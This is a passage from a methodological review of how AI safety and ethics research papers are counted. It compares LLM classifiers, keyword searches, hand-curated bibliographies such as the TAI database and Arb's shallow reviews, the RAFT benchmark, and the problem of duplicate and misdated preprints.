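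The two projects differ more in the early years. Adversarial robustness was the tracker's largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, but in Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about interpreting or monitoring models. Part of the difference may come from the different venues, and part may come from a rule in Silva and Oduro's prompt that puts robustness research on narrow vision models under reliability. The two projects could easily have reached similar totals for 2020 by counting rather different papers.

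### Whose harms the definition counts

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. These frameworks list the dangers that will make a company act, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most leave out racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory outcomes. Silva and Oduro argue that choosing such a definition means choosing whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity.

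In Silva and Oduro's data, 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the prompt puts research on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they don't base their argument on it.

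A fairer test uses all 254 papers on race, whichever class they are in. Only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. Both methods are meant to make models less harmful, so these papers could naturally have called this a safety failure, but they present it as bias.

The counts can't show why researchers draw the line there. Wynter's theory offers one explanation. Another is that research on discrimination had its own conferences and vocabulary before "safety" became common in machine learning, and authors use the words their readers expect.

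The narrow definition has practical advantages. It keeps general gains in reliability from counting as progress on safety. It also makes small subfields visible, since a few dozen papers on catastrophic risks would be hard to notice in a total that included all research on fairness and robustness. If a project publishes every class, as Silva and Oduro plan to do, readers who prefer a broader definition can add the classes together. Keeping bias out of the safety class doesn't have to imply that bias matters less, but Silva and Oduro warn that companies and funders could treat the boundary as a ranking.

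### A keyword search before the model

Roytburg and Miller first searched for papers that matched a safety or ethics keyword, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter the 11,831 results, which left 6,442. The published version of their paper gives yearly totals for safety and ethics combined, which rise from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and fall to 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 total is lower only because the data lack that year's NeurIPS and ICML proceedings.

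They describe 2,874 of the 6,442 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. These labels come from the keywords, although Gemini was also prompted to give a category. Suppose Gemini keeps a paper on accountability because it is ethics research, but the paper's only matching keyword is "explainability", which is on the safety list. The paper then counts as purely about safety.

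Gemini's decisions usually matched people's. Roytburg and Miller sampled 120 decisions and had two annotators judge the same papers independently. Gemini agreed with one annotator on 109 papers and with the other on 113, while the annotators agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure is probably raw agreement, uncorrected for chance.

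All 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so this check can't reveal what the search missed. The keywords also set a ceiling on the recall of the whole method:

**overall recall = recall of the keywords × recall of the model on papers that match**

The keyword search found 90.67% of the safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's own test, so even a perfect model couldn't have raised recall above that. Real recall is probably much lower, because the keywords printed in the appendix include "jailbreaking" and "AI alignment research" but not "jailbreak" or "alignment" alone. If the search needed exact phrases, it could have missed an abstract about jailbreak attacks on aligned models.

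Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own corpus and compared the two sets of labels. The rows are Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the columns are the categories that Silva and Oduro's first stage assigned to the same papers.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
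| Ethics | 2,091 | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18% | 19% | 45% | 18% |

The two projects mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but Silva and Oduro classify only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Silva and Oduro attribute this to different definitions, since Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification in safety. They suggest that readers who want a broader count can add the reliability class to the safety class.

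That would reconcile only part of the difference, because even with reliability included, 32% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers are still classified as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. But a broad definition of safety might well include methods that keep a learning system from taking dangerous actions. Some of the 32% may be Roytburg and Miller's false positives, and others may be papers that Silva and Oduro's model wrongly excluded.

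The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much the keyword approach missed. Silva and Oduro's first stage found 3,172 safety papers, of which perhaps 700 came from the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings that Roytburg and Miller didn't have. Roytburg and Miller's list contains roughly 30% of the remaining 2,500, based on the table's count of about 680 matched papers in the safety class.

The keywords probably don't account for the whole gap, because Silva and Oduro's first stage kept doubtful papers and Gemini rejected some papers that matched the keywords. Still, a project with a broad definition should find most of the papers that a project with a narrow definition finds, so the keyword search probably excluded many relevant papers.

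### Collections that grow from a starting set

Other projects begin with a set of known papers. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong contributor asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The contributor then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read about 3,000 that it had classified with high confidence as AI safety research. The database now has almost 4,000 papers.

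The citation rule favours researchers who draw on the same literature as the starting papers. Someone who works on safe robots and cites mostly control engineering could easily fail to qualify. The contributor acknowledges that the database is biased towards its starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. After readers pointed out missing sources, the contributor found that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their own corpus because the posts usually lack useful metadata.

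Recent papers also qualify more easily than old ones. Suppose only 50 of the 350 starting papers existed in 2020. To qualify, an author writing that year would have had to cite three of those 50, while an author in 2025 could choose from nearly all 350. The yearly count would rise even if researchers produced the same number of safety papers every year. The contributor expects the database to lack papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular. The database is useful for finding papers, but a growth curve drawn from it would be too steep.

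*S2ORC Safety* is a set of 16,806 papers selected by their text instead of their citations. Algorithmic Research Group published the set. It took computer-science papers from S2ORC, a large collection of research papers, computed an embedding of each paper's text, and clustered papers with similar embeddings. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the clusters and then labelled individual papers. The group reran the labelling on suspicious exclusions and dropped 304 records that had neither a title nor an abstract.

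Screening whole clusters saves money but can exclude safety papers grouped with papers on other topics. For example, a paper on reward hacking by walking robots might be in a cluster about robot movement, and would be lost if the model rejected that cluster. The second round of labelling may have recovered some of these papers, but the dataset's description doesn't give the criteria for treating an exclusion as suspicious.

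The group also publishes a collection of about 1.12 million computer-science papers. If that was the starting corpus, 1.5% of it is safety research under the description's "broad-tent" definition. The description warns users not to treat the labels as ground truth.

### Prompts, models and abstracts

A small change to a prompt can make a model classify many papers differently. Silva and Oduro's first prompt, which favoured inclusion in doubtful cases, selected 45% more safety papers than remained after the second prompt. Roytburg and Miller's prompt excludes datasets and surveys without a new contribution to ethics or safety, so a collection of test questions about dangerous behaviour might not count.

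Teams usually adjust their prompts after looking at the results. The tracker's team revised its prompt to produce classifications it considered fair. It published the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, but no accuracy figures. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that rates new papers for their relevance to AI safety, reported false positives and false negatives and was still changing the prompts. Scores from before and after a prompt change aren't comparable unless someone also runs the new prompt on the old papers.

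Applying the same prompt to every year doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Silva and Oduro classify attacks on narrow vision models as reliability and attacks on language models as safety. A research group that tricked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore have moved into the safety class without changing its basic question. Part of the increase in safety papers comes from researchers switching to newer systems in this way, not from new interest in safety, though some would call this real growth because chatbots can do more harm than image classifiers.

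This can explain only some of the growth. Silva and Oduro counted 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness. Even if all of them came out in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, more than 20 times the 2020 total.

The boundary between interpretability and explainability could also affect the total. Silva and Oduro count research as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even in toy models, but put explanations of narrow or deployed models under reliability. Many abstracts could fit either description. If half of the tracker's interpretability papers belonged under explainability, its safety total would fall from 2,328 to about 2,000.

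People can review such cases when there are few enough of them. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, researchers reviewed the categories GPT-4o had assigned and changed some. They noted that some papers touch on several areas and have no clear best category.

Changing models may also introduce errors. The contributor who built the Claude database switched from Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 partway through, so the same model didn't classify every paper. Companies also update and withdraw models. Silva and Oduro used models whose weights anyone can download, which makes their work easier to repeat later. But they ran them at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the output, so the same model might classify a borderline paper differently on a second run. None of their checks measured how often this happens. Such random errors would largely cancel out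 in a total of thousands of papers, but they could noticeably change the count for a subfield with 10.

Authors who stress safety in an abstract to suit reviewers or funders may also mislead the model. Silva and Oduro's second stage should screen out papers that mention safety only in passing, and the proportion of papers that passed it rose over time, which suggests that authors weren't just adding a token sentence. But an author who presents an ordinary method as safety research throughout the abstract would probably pass, because a model given only the title and abstract can't check whether the experiments support that claim.

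A researcher could estimate how much sentences about motivation affect the classifier by deleting them from a sample of abstracts, running it again and counting how many papers change class. Comparing these labels with the judgements of people who had read the full papers would show how many should have changed. Doing both for early and recent years would show whether the problem has grown, which matters more for the trend than the problem's average size.

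## Reading lists and databases compiled by hand

For years, people usually found out what AI safety researchers had written by asking someone who kept a list. Several people kept such lists, mostly in their spare time, for donors and newcomers. Other researchers have since used the lists to plot growth curves and to train and test classifiers.

A person who knows the field can include work that a keyword search would probably miss. For example, Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report "Utility Indifference" is about making an AI indifferent to whether people blow it up, so that it has no reason to seize the detonator. Its abstract contains neither "safety" nor "alignment". A curator can also include influential blog posts, and can try to judge why someone wrote a paper. But one person can read only so much, and their choices depend partly on taste, so others may find them hard to reproduce.

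### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which they define as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They wanted to help donors compare safety organisations by their research, and to give other people a base for future reviews.

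A work had to pass four tests:

- The challenge of making TAI turn out well directly motivates the work, and the work substantively informs that challenge.
- It has substantive content on safety, not just on capabilities.
- Its intended readers are researchers. Popular books and recruiting material are out.
- It meets a low standard of seriousness, which anything accepted by arXiv would pass. Blog posts qualify only if they are notable in the community.

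Riedel and Deibel's first test, which decides most cases, excludes a paper if someone would probably have written it without any concern about TAI. They concede that this is subjective but thought the alternatives were worse. Including everything relevant to safety would let in every paper on adversarial examples. Requiring authors to mention TAI would exclude papers whose authors left it out because their colleagues would find it strange.

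The accepted works fall into two groups. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of transformative AI (TAI) systems, including alignment, robustness, verification and decision theory. Meta safety covers forecasting, governance, policy and deployment strategy. Philosophy can fall into either group. Work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, counts as technical because it bears on how an AI should make decisions, while work on how society ought to deploy TAI counts as meta.

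Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on TAI safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, to point out missing papers, and nearly all replied. They also took references from existing reviews and bibliographies. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formally written research that these organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. Roughly 570 other items are older, come from elsewhere, or are web posts.

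Riedel and Deibel largely restricted their analysis to the 360. A chart of all 930 items by year could show a false surge in 2016, when thorough coverage begins. They also kept and tagged the papers they rejected, and tagged borderline cases for another look, so others can check their judgement.

### The dip in 2020

The number of technical papers from the safety organisations fell by almost a third in 2020, although Riedel and Deibel had expected the number of papers to keep rising.

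| | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Technical papers from everyone else | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| All technical papers | 92 | 82 | −11% |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. Web posts rose from 125 to 161. The announcement is a little ambiguous about whether those figures include the papers. If they do, posts alone rose from 33 to 79.

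The pandemic seems an unlikely explanation, even though most of the fall was in conference papers, because there is no sign of a general slump. Riedel and Deibel point out that meta-safety conference papers increased that year. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 36% more papers in 2020 than in 2019, and the LessWrong tracker's small count of safety papers at those conferences also rose.

Late discovery is a more plausible explanation. Riedel and Deibel compiled the data before the year was over. Authors take time to tell their organisations about new papers, and a review can't cite work that appeared after it. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but couldn't see why it wouldn't also affect meta safety. It may have affected technical papers more because the largest technical contributors included DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel later remarked that small organisations were more likely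 to answer emails, so the curators may have relied more on old reviews for the big laboratories.

That doesn't fit perfectly. Nobody could supply a list of papers from outside the safety organisations, so those papers should have been the hardest to find, yet their number went up. Some researchers may really have moved to other employers or begun publishing without a safety organisation's support. The total across all employers fell by only ten papers, which is well within ordinary variation for counts of this size. So the main thing to explain is why the safety organisations' share of the total dropped from 79% to 61%.

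Researchers may also have switched from papers to blog posts. The number of posts rose enough to make up for the missing papers, but a typical post is a smaller piece of work. Riedel and Deibel also call their own selection of posts "very haphazard". MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default, but this can't explain much of the fall, which appeared at many organisations, including the four largest technical contributors.

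Their dating rule makes the dip more puzzling, because it counts some older preprints in the year they were formally published, which should have raised the 2020 count. Chance could explain part of the dip. If papers came out independently and at a steady rate, two years would differ by at least as much as 73 and 50 do about one time in 25. That is unusual but not extraordinary, particularly for a pattern someone noticed after looking at several charts.

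Riedel and Deibel cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. Their caution seems right for the trend, though the database is still useful for finding papers. They planned further reviews, but no data from after December 2020 seem to have appeared.

### A similar decline, and its cause

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected alignment writing from many sources during AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects. For arXiv papers, they started with Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers from other bibliographies or on their own judgement. They accepted only papers that were clearly relevant.

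The project's first chart showed posts on the Alignment Forum growing rapidly while arXiv papers declined in recent years. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the post that summarises the project, calls the decline spurious. When a reader asked how the team knew, one member explained that many of the lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them.

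To fill the gap, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier. They converted each title and abstract into an embedding and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the hand-picked alignment papers from other papers they cited. Then they scored everything in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and kept papers above 75%, a threshold they chose by checking the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming some of the papers. With these additions, the number of arXiv papers rose rapidly.

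This is good evidence that the apparent decline was not real, but weaker evidence about how fast the field grew. Papers normally cite only existing work, so the papers used as negative examples were probably older, on average, than the alignment papers. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise recent vocabulary. The arXiv category was also growing, so even a constant rate of false positives would have added more irrelevant papers each year.

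The published data let users separate the hand-picked papers from those the classifier added. According to the documentation for version 1.0 of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), each arXiv record has fields for a hand label, the classifier's score and the paper's distance from the curated set, where 0 means a curated paper and 1 means a paper that a curated paper cites. Someone who wants a consistent series can therefore use the classifier to select papers for every year, instead of adding its selections to the hand-picked papers.

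Kirchner and colleagues sorted the collection's papers and posts into five groups: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (mainly language models), governance and value alignment. The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, and most of the work in that group was on the Alignment Forum. A count limited to arXiv would leave out much of this work and make the field look more applied than it was.

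### Whose papers get on the list

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the TAI database soon after its release. He thought it favoured organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, over individual researchers. His first example was two papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, which had co-authors at DeepMind. It omitted the other paper, a test of image classifiers on corrupted photographs, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations.

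Steinhardt was especially worried about PhD students. He said that Hendrycks and another student, Aditi Raghunathan, would have been at or near the top of the citation rankings in most years if the database had included all of their safety-relevant work, though he noted that he was biased because he had worked with Raghunathan. He also named missing papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen on proving that a network will resist certain attacks. The database included DeepMind papers on almost identical topics, some of which followed up on Wong's.

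Riedel agreed that there was a bias, but said it was towards safety organisations of any size. He and Deibel could ask an organisation what it had produced, but had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. He added the papers Steinhardt named, but predicted he would drop them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term. When Steinhardt said that about half of the DeepMind papers should then be dropped too, Riedel said he would drop most of those as well.

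That answer deals with the unequal treatment but not with the disagreement about the rule itself. Steinhardt thought it unreasonable to exclude a paper because someone else would probably have written something similar within a few years. He also suspected that a curator who tries to judge motives will end up relying on an organisation's name. He thought papers on verifying neural networks would have reliably qualified if MIRI had written them and nobody had taken them up. Wong and Raghunathan's work was in doubt even though it had opened up a line of research that many academics then joined, which seemed to him strictly better.

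Riedel replied that by "motivation" he meant that the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not that the author was altruistic. MIRI would probably have explained that connection in the paper, which would have made it easier for him to see or, he admitted, perhaps to be fooled by. He needed criteria that didn't require him to judge quality, because he wasn't an expert in the field and ran the database as a side project.

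Steinhardt suggested including early work that had started an important line of research. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't carry it out. He would need to know how often TAI safety papers cited the work, not just its total citations. He and Deibel had already tried following citations, but this turned up too few new papers for the time it took.

Steinhardt had the stronger argument about consistency, and Riedel largely conceded it. Riedel's point about labour is also hard to rebut, because two people without experts can't apply a rule that requires expert judgement on every paper. But the choice of rule affects the counts. If Riedel had removed most of the robustness papers as he planned, the counts for 2019 and earlier would have fallen, and a reader comparing the two editions might have mistaken his new criteria for a change in the field.

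### Other lists and their latest editions

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, used to publish the best-known yearly survey of the field, comparing safety organisations' research with their budgets to decide where to donate. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarised new work, and Shah kept a spreadsheet of the summaries. The consultancy Arb Research began its "shallow reviews" in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. The latest is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

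| List | Years | Size | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI database | Mainly 2016–2020 | About 930 items | No newer data seem to have appeared |
| Larks's reviews | 2016–2021 | Six yearly reviews | Stopped |
| *Alignment Newsletter* | From 2018 | 420 summaries in the data of Kirchner and colleagues | Seems to have stopped in 2022 |
| Alignment research dataset | From 2022 | 14,271 documents in a 2024 copy | Volunteers took it over |
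| Shallow reviews | 2023–2025 | 700 to 800 links in the third | Third covers the year to 30 November 2025 |

Larks worked from public information and a few questions to each organisation. Larks reviewed whole organisations, some of which also worked on other subjects, so the reviews include some items that are clearly not AI safety research. The source list for 2021, for example, has a statement by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on the attack on the US Capitol and several papers on coercion and reputation in foreign policy.

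CHAI produced so much that Larks covered only a sample of the papers that seemed most interesting, and remarked that a group with a single report would have had complete coverage. A count of Larks's entries would therefore understate both the output and the growth of the most productive groups.

When a paper was absent from the reviews, readers couldn't tell whether Larks had missed it, run out of time or thought it was bad. Larks thought the field had attracted a considerable amount of poor work, but mostly followed the custom of ignoring it instead of criticising it. Larks was also sceptical of linking existential risk to near-term issues such as algorithmic bias, so the reviews are not a guide to AI safety research in the broad sense.

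By the 2021 edition, Larks was spending more time collecting information and less time analysing it, and was looking for a research assistant. That edition seems to have been the last, and in 2023 the first shallow review referred to "the late Larks reviews". The field was still growing, which may be part of the reason Larks stopped.

Volunteers at StampyAI, who run a question-and-answer site about AI safety, now maintain a version of the alignment research dataset called the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. It includes recommended readings, YouTube material and the site's own answers, and automatically collects whole websites, such as Gwern Branwen's blog and Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*. The curators choose mostly websites, not individual papers, so the total of 14,271 documents is a poor guide to the number of research papers. According to the dataset's description, its LessWrong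 posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

Arb's team organises its reviews by research agenda, a loose grouping of work with similar methods, aims or leaders. For the 2025 edition, the team collected more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700, though the review's introduction gives the total as 800. The team spent about two hours on each entry. The review covers technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, and leaves out misuse, policy and strategy. The boundary isn't strict, since the review lists six outputs on testing models for dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, which is usually a misuse concern.

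The number of outputs listed under an agenda is a poor measure of how much research is going on. The 2025 review lists only 18 outputs for "iterative alignment" (improving a model by training on what it generates), but estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time. It lists 22 for control (safeguards against misaligned models), even though the LessWrong tracker found about 50 times as many conference papers on alignment training as on control. Much control research doesn't appear at conferences, and a reviewer who wants to help newcomers has little reason to list hundreds of similar training papers. Adding up the agendas' totals would also count some papers more than once, because a paper can belong to several agendas.

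A reader from AE Studio, an AI company whose work the 2025 edition covered, reported a newer kind of error, in which three outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles. The reader also said that a listed critique of the company's work didn't seem to exist. The link to that critique contained placeholder text. The reader blamed a language model for the errors. Replying to another question, Arb's team said it had written the review itself and had documented how it used such models. A few false entries won't affect a total of 700, but they could mislead someone studying an agenda with only three outputs.

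The team has talked about updating the review continuously instead of once a year. That would help readers find new work, but it would make growth harder to measure unless the team also saved dated copies.

### How effort turns into a trend

The fraction of papers that a curator lists depends on the curator's time as well as their taste, so a list can grow at a different rate from the field it covers. Suppose a curator can read 200 papers a year and lists half of them. If the field grows from 200 papers a year to 800, the list will still gain 100 a year, and the field will seem to have stopped growing. If the curator then hires three assistants, the list could gain 400 papers the following year even if researchers publish no more than before.

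The first of these errors is probably more common, because most curators worked part-time and the field was growing quickly. It would make hand-compiled lists understate growth. Starting a list tends to make growth look faster than it was, because curators usually look harder for new papers than for old ones.

Comparing lists is of limited help because curators borrow from one another. Shah believed that the TAI database contained every article from his newsletter up to a certain date. Kirchner and colleagues started from that database, and StampyAI's volunteers built on their collection. A paper that Shah overlooked in 2019 was therefore less likely to reach the three later collections, and one he liked could appear in all of them without anyone judging it again.

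A curator could reduce these problems by recording how many candidates they considered each year, where they found each paper and how long they spent searching. If the number of candidates doubled while search time stayed the same, readers would know to distrust a flat count of listed papers. Riedel and Deibel's tags for rejected and borderline papers are a good start.

### Using a list to test classifiers

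*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel co-authored, reused those rejected papers in a benchmark of 11 practical text-classification tasks. One task is to decide whether a work in the TAI database counts as TAI safety research. A system receives the database's inclusion criteria and 50 labelled examples, then classifies 1,639 other works from details such as title, abstract and year.

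Alex and colleagues compared several language models with crowd workers, who received the same criteria and examples as the models. Five workers voted on each of 100 works. The comparison used macro-averaged F1 scores, as ETO did.

| Method | TAI task | Average of all 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with examples | 0.656 | 0.627 |
| GPT-2 with examples | 0.612 | 0.458 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 | 0.735 |
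| AdaBoost, using counts of words and phrases | 0.556 | 0.514 |
| GPT-3 without examples | 0.362 | 0.292 |
| Always choosing the more common class | 0.344 | 0.331 |

The last row implies that the two classes were almost equal in size, at about 52% and 48%, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The crowd workers did only moderately better, despite having the full criteria. They labelled only 100 works, so GPT-3's small lead over them could easily be chance. Alex and colleagues attribute the workers' difficulty to a lack of expertise in AI safety. That is probably part of it, but Steinhardt and Riedel's exchange showed that experts also find it hard to judge motivation from an abstract.

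In 2021, GPT-3 given a written definition but no examples did little better than a rule that gives every work the same label. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported the first system to beat the human baseline across the whole benchmark, averaging 75.8% against 73.5%. That average includes tasks on banking queries and tweets, so it is weak evidence of how well the system recognised safety research.

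Some labels are also questionable. The 50 examples include "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?", a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom about physical disasters such as a microscopic black hole destroying the Earth. Its label is TAI safety research, though the abstract never mentions AI. A model that followed the written criteria would probably reject it and lose a point. If many labels are like this, a higher score could partly reflect better imitation of the curators' habits.

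A good score on this test set wouldn't carry over to a real corpus, and ETO's validation scores probably don't either. The test set is split almost evenly between the two classes, and many of its works came from safety reading lists, whereas most papers in a large corpus are irrelevant and easier to reject.

Rerunning the test today would raise two further problems. The correct labels have been public since 2020, so a recent model's training data may include them. The database also ends that year, so the test has no papers about ChatGPT or the jailbreaks that followed it. A classifier could get every answer right and still miss much of the safety research published since.

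## Preprints, conference versions and the dating of papers

Even a perfect classifier would not settle how many times to count a piece of research, or in which year. *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024) argues that studies of science must distinguish publishing a text from publishing an idea or result. Indexes list texts, while people who ask how fast AI safety research is growing mostly want to know about results.

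### One paper under different rules

Suppose two researchers invent a test for hidden goals in chatbots. They describe it in a forum post in September 2023, put a full paper on arXiv in November, and present a short version at a workshop in December. The paper appears in conference proceedings in July 2024 under a new title.

| Counting rule | Times counted | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles only | 0 | None |
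| arXiv preprints only | 1 | 2023 |
| Main conference papers only | 1 | 2024 |
| Merge all versions and use the earliest year | 1 | 2023 |
| Use the preprint's year until formal publication, then the publication year | 1 | 2023 at first, 2024 later |
| Count the preprint and the conference paper separately | 2 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Count every version | 4 | Three in 2023, one in 2024 |

ETO merges versions and uses the earliest year, but it will count this paper twice if its software doesn't match the retitled version to the original. DBLP deliberately keeps the two versions apart because it treats an arXiv paper as an independent publication. It labels arXiv papers "informal publications", so users can leave them out. DBLP also copies new arXiv records once a month and ignores later revisions. If the two researchers changed the title on arXiv to match the proceedings, DBLP would still show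 the old one, and merging its records by title would miss the match.

Leaving out preprints doesn't remove every duplicate. Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly to avoid double counting, but they included workshop papers that appear in official proceedings. They could therefore have counted the workshop and conference versions of the same work separately.

OpenAlex tries to group versions of the same paper, with mixed results. In *OpenAlex*, Borrego and Urbano (2025) found two records for one *Nature* article. The record taken from the medical index PubMed had 66,550 citations, while the *Nature* record had 3,729.

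Part of the difficulty is that an OpenAlex record can hold only one DOI. Rizzetto and Peroni (2023) point this out in *Mapping bibliographic metadata collections*. They compared OpenAlex with another open database and found 173,513 publications there that matched more than one OpenAlex record, including one that matched 1,051. This was only about 0.2% of the publications they could compare, but they could detect duplicates only where the other database had already joined the versions, so the true rate is probably higher.

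### How ETO merges records

ETO's sources often list the same article, so its software looks for duplicates in three steps:

1. It simplifies titles and abstracts by removing accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces.
2. It sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than 10 times in the corpus. These tend to be short or generic records that would cause many false matches.
3. It compares the remaining records and treats two as the same article if they pass any one of the tests below.

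- They match on at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI.
- They match on one of those four, and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- Their titles and abstracts are nearly identical, and they have the same year.

For the last test, the software turns each title and abstract into a short code called a simhash, based on overlapping sequences of three characters. Similar texts get similar codes, and ETO allows the codes to differ in at most two places. ETO chose these rules by testing several versions on pairs of records that people had marked as true or false duplicates. Its documentation doesn't give the resulting error rate.

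If the two researchers had kept their title, it would have been enough for a match along with their last names, even though the years differ. An unchanged abstract would work in place of the title, but authors who rewrite a title often revise the abstract too, and one different word prevents an exact match. The reference lists may also differ, because reviewers may have asked for more references. The test for nearly identical text doesn't apply, because one record is dated 2023 and the other 2024. If only the author names match, ETO would count two articles.

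Matching records by DOI misses some duplicates. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025) notes that a preprint and its published version sometimes have separate DOIs. arXiv asks authors to add the published version's DOI to their preprint, but many don't. Even a single version can have two DOIs. *Double trouble with DOIs*, a post by the DOI registration agency Crossref, reports that 4,240 of 524,496 tested DOIs (0.8%) had an unmarked duplicate.

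ETO acknowledges that missing data also prevents matches. Many of its articles have no abstract, and 21% have no author data. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of records in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, lacked an abstract and 64% listed no references. They cite a study that found several large publishers, including Elsevier and IEEE, supplied no abstracts to Crossref in 2023 and 2024. A paper can therefore have an abstract on arXiv but none in the record of its published version.

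ETO's rules can also merge different papers, which makes the count too low. If two teams each publish a paper called "AI Alignment: A Survey" in the same year, the records match on title and year. If one team publishes "Progress in AI Safety 2024" and then "Progress in AI Safety 2025", the rules could merge them because the titles are identical once the software removes the numbers.

When merging records, OpenAIRE, another open index, ignores dates and abstracts but keeps records with different authors separate. This would keep the two surveys separate, but it would also split a paper into two records if it gained an author between the preprint and the published version.

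### How many preprints appear elsewhere, and under what title

The number of duplicates depends on how many preprints later appear in a journal or conference, and how many of those change title. The largest study of this in computer science is *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It also illustrates the dating problem, since it appeared in the journal *Scientometrics* in 2020 but on arXiv only in 2023.

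One study looked at 141,961 computer-science preprints first posted between 2008 and 2017. arXiv's own records gave a DOI or a place of publication for 28.7% of them. A search of Crossref and DBLP for the same title and first author found another 37.0%.

To find retitled papers, researchers trained a language model on preprints whose titles had changed between versions on arXiv. One paper on segmenting images of rectal cancer had four different titles in four versions. The model compared the titles of a preprint and a possible match, and the researchers also required the preprint's first author to be among the match's authors. This matched another 11.4% of the preprints.

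In total, 77% of the preprints had appeared in a journal, conference or other formal publication. About 15% of these had a new title (11.4 ÷ 77.1). The retitling figure is uncertain because the model was right on only 78% of test pairs.

The publication rate fell over the decade. Lin, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth in preprints, but they collected their data in 2019, when the newest preprints were only about two years old. The overall rate of 77% is still the usual estimate. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) both cite it, although it describes preprints that are now about nine years old or more.

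Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023) similarly found, in *PreprintResolver*, that 78% of computer-science preprints on arXiv had neither a DOI nor a journal reference in their records. They searched four databases for a random sample of 1,000 such preprints from before 2022 and found published versions of 603. They found 511 of these through DBLP but only 299 through OpenAlex, so a project that relied on OpenAlex alone would have missed about half.

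Of the preprints posted before 2022, 24% already carried publication details. Adding these to the ones the tool could trace gives an overall publication rate of about 70%. The true rate is probably higher, because the tool misses many retitled papers. It matches a 60-character title only if at most two characters differ, unless a database links directly to the arXiv record.

### Effects on the level and on growth

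Duplicates raise a yearly total, but they don't affect growth unless they become more or less common:

**measured growth = true growth × (records per paper at the end ÷ records per paper at the start)**

If a project merged every duplicate except retitled papers, and the 11.4% figure still held, every 100 preprints would leave about 11 extra records. If that happened every year, each yearly total would be up to 11% too high, but the growth rate would be correct.

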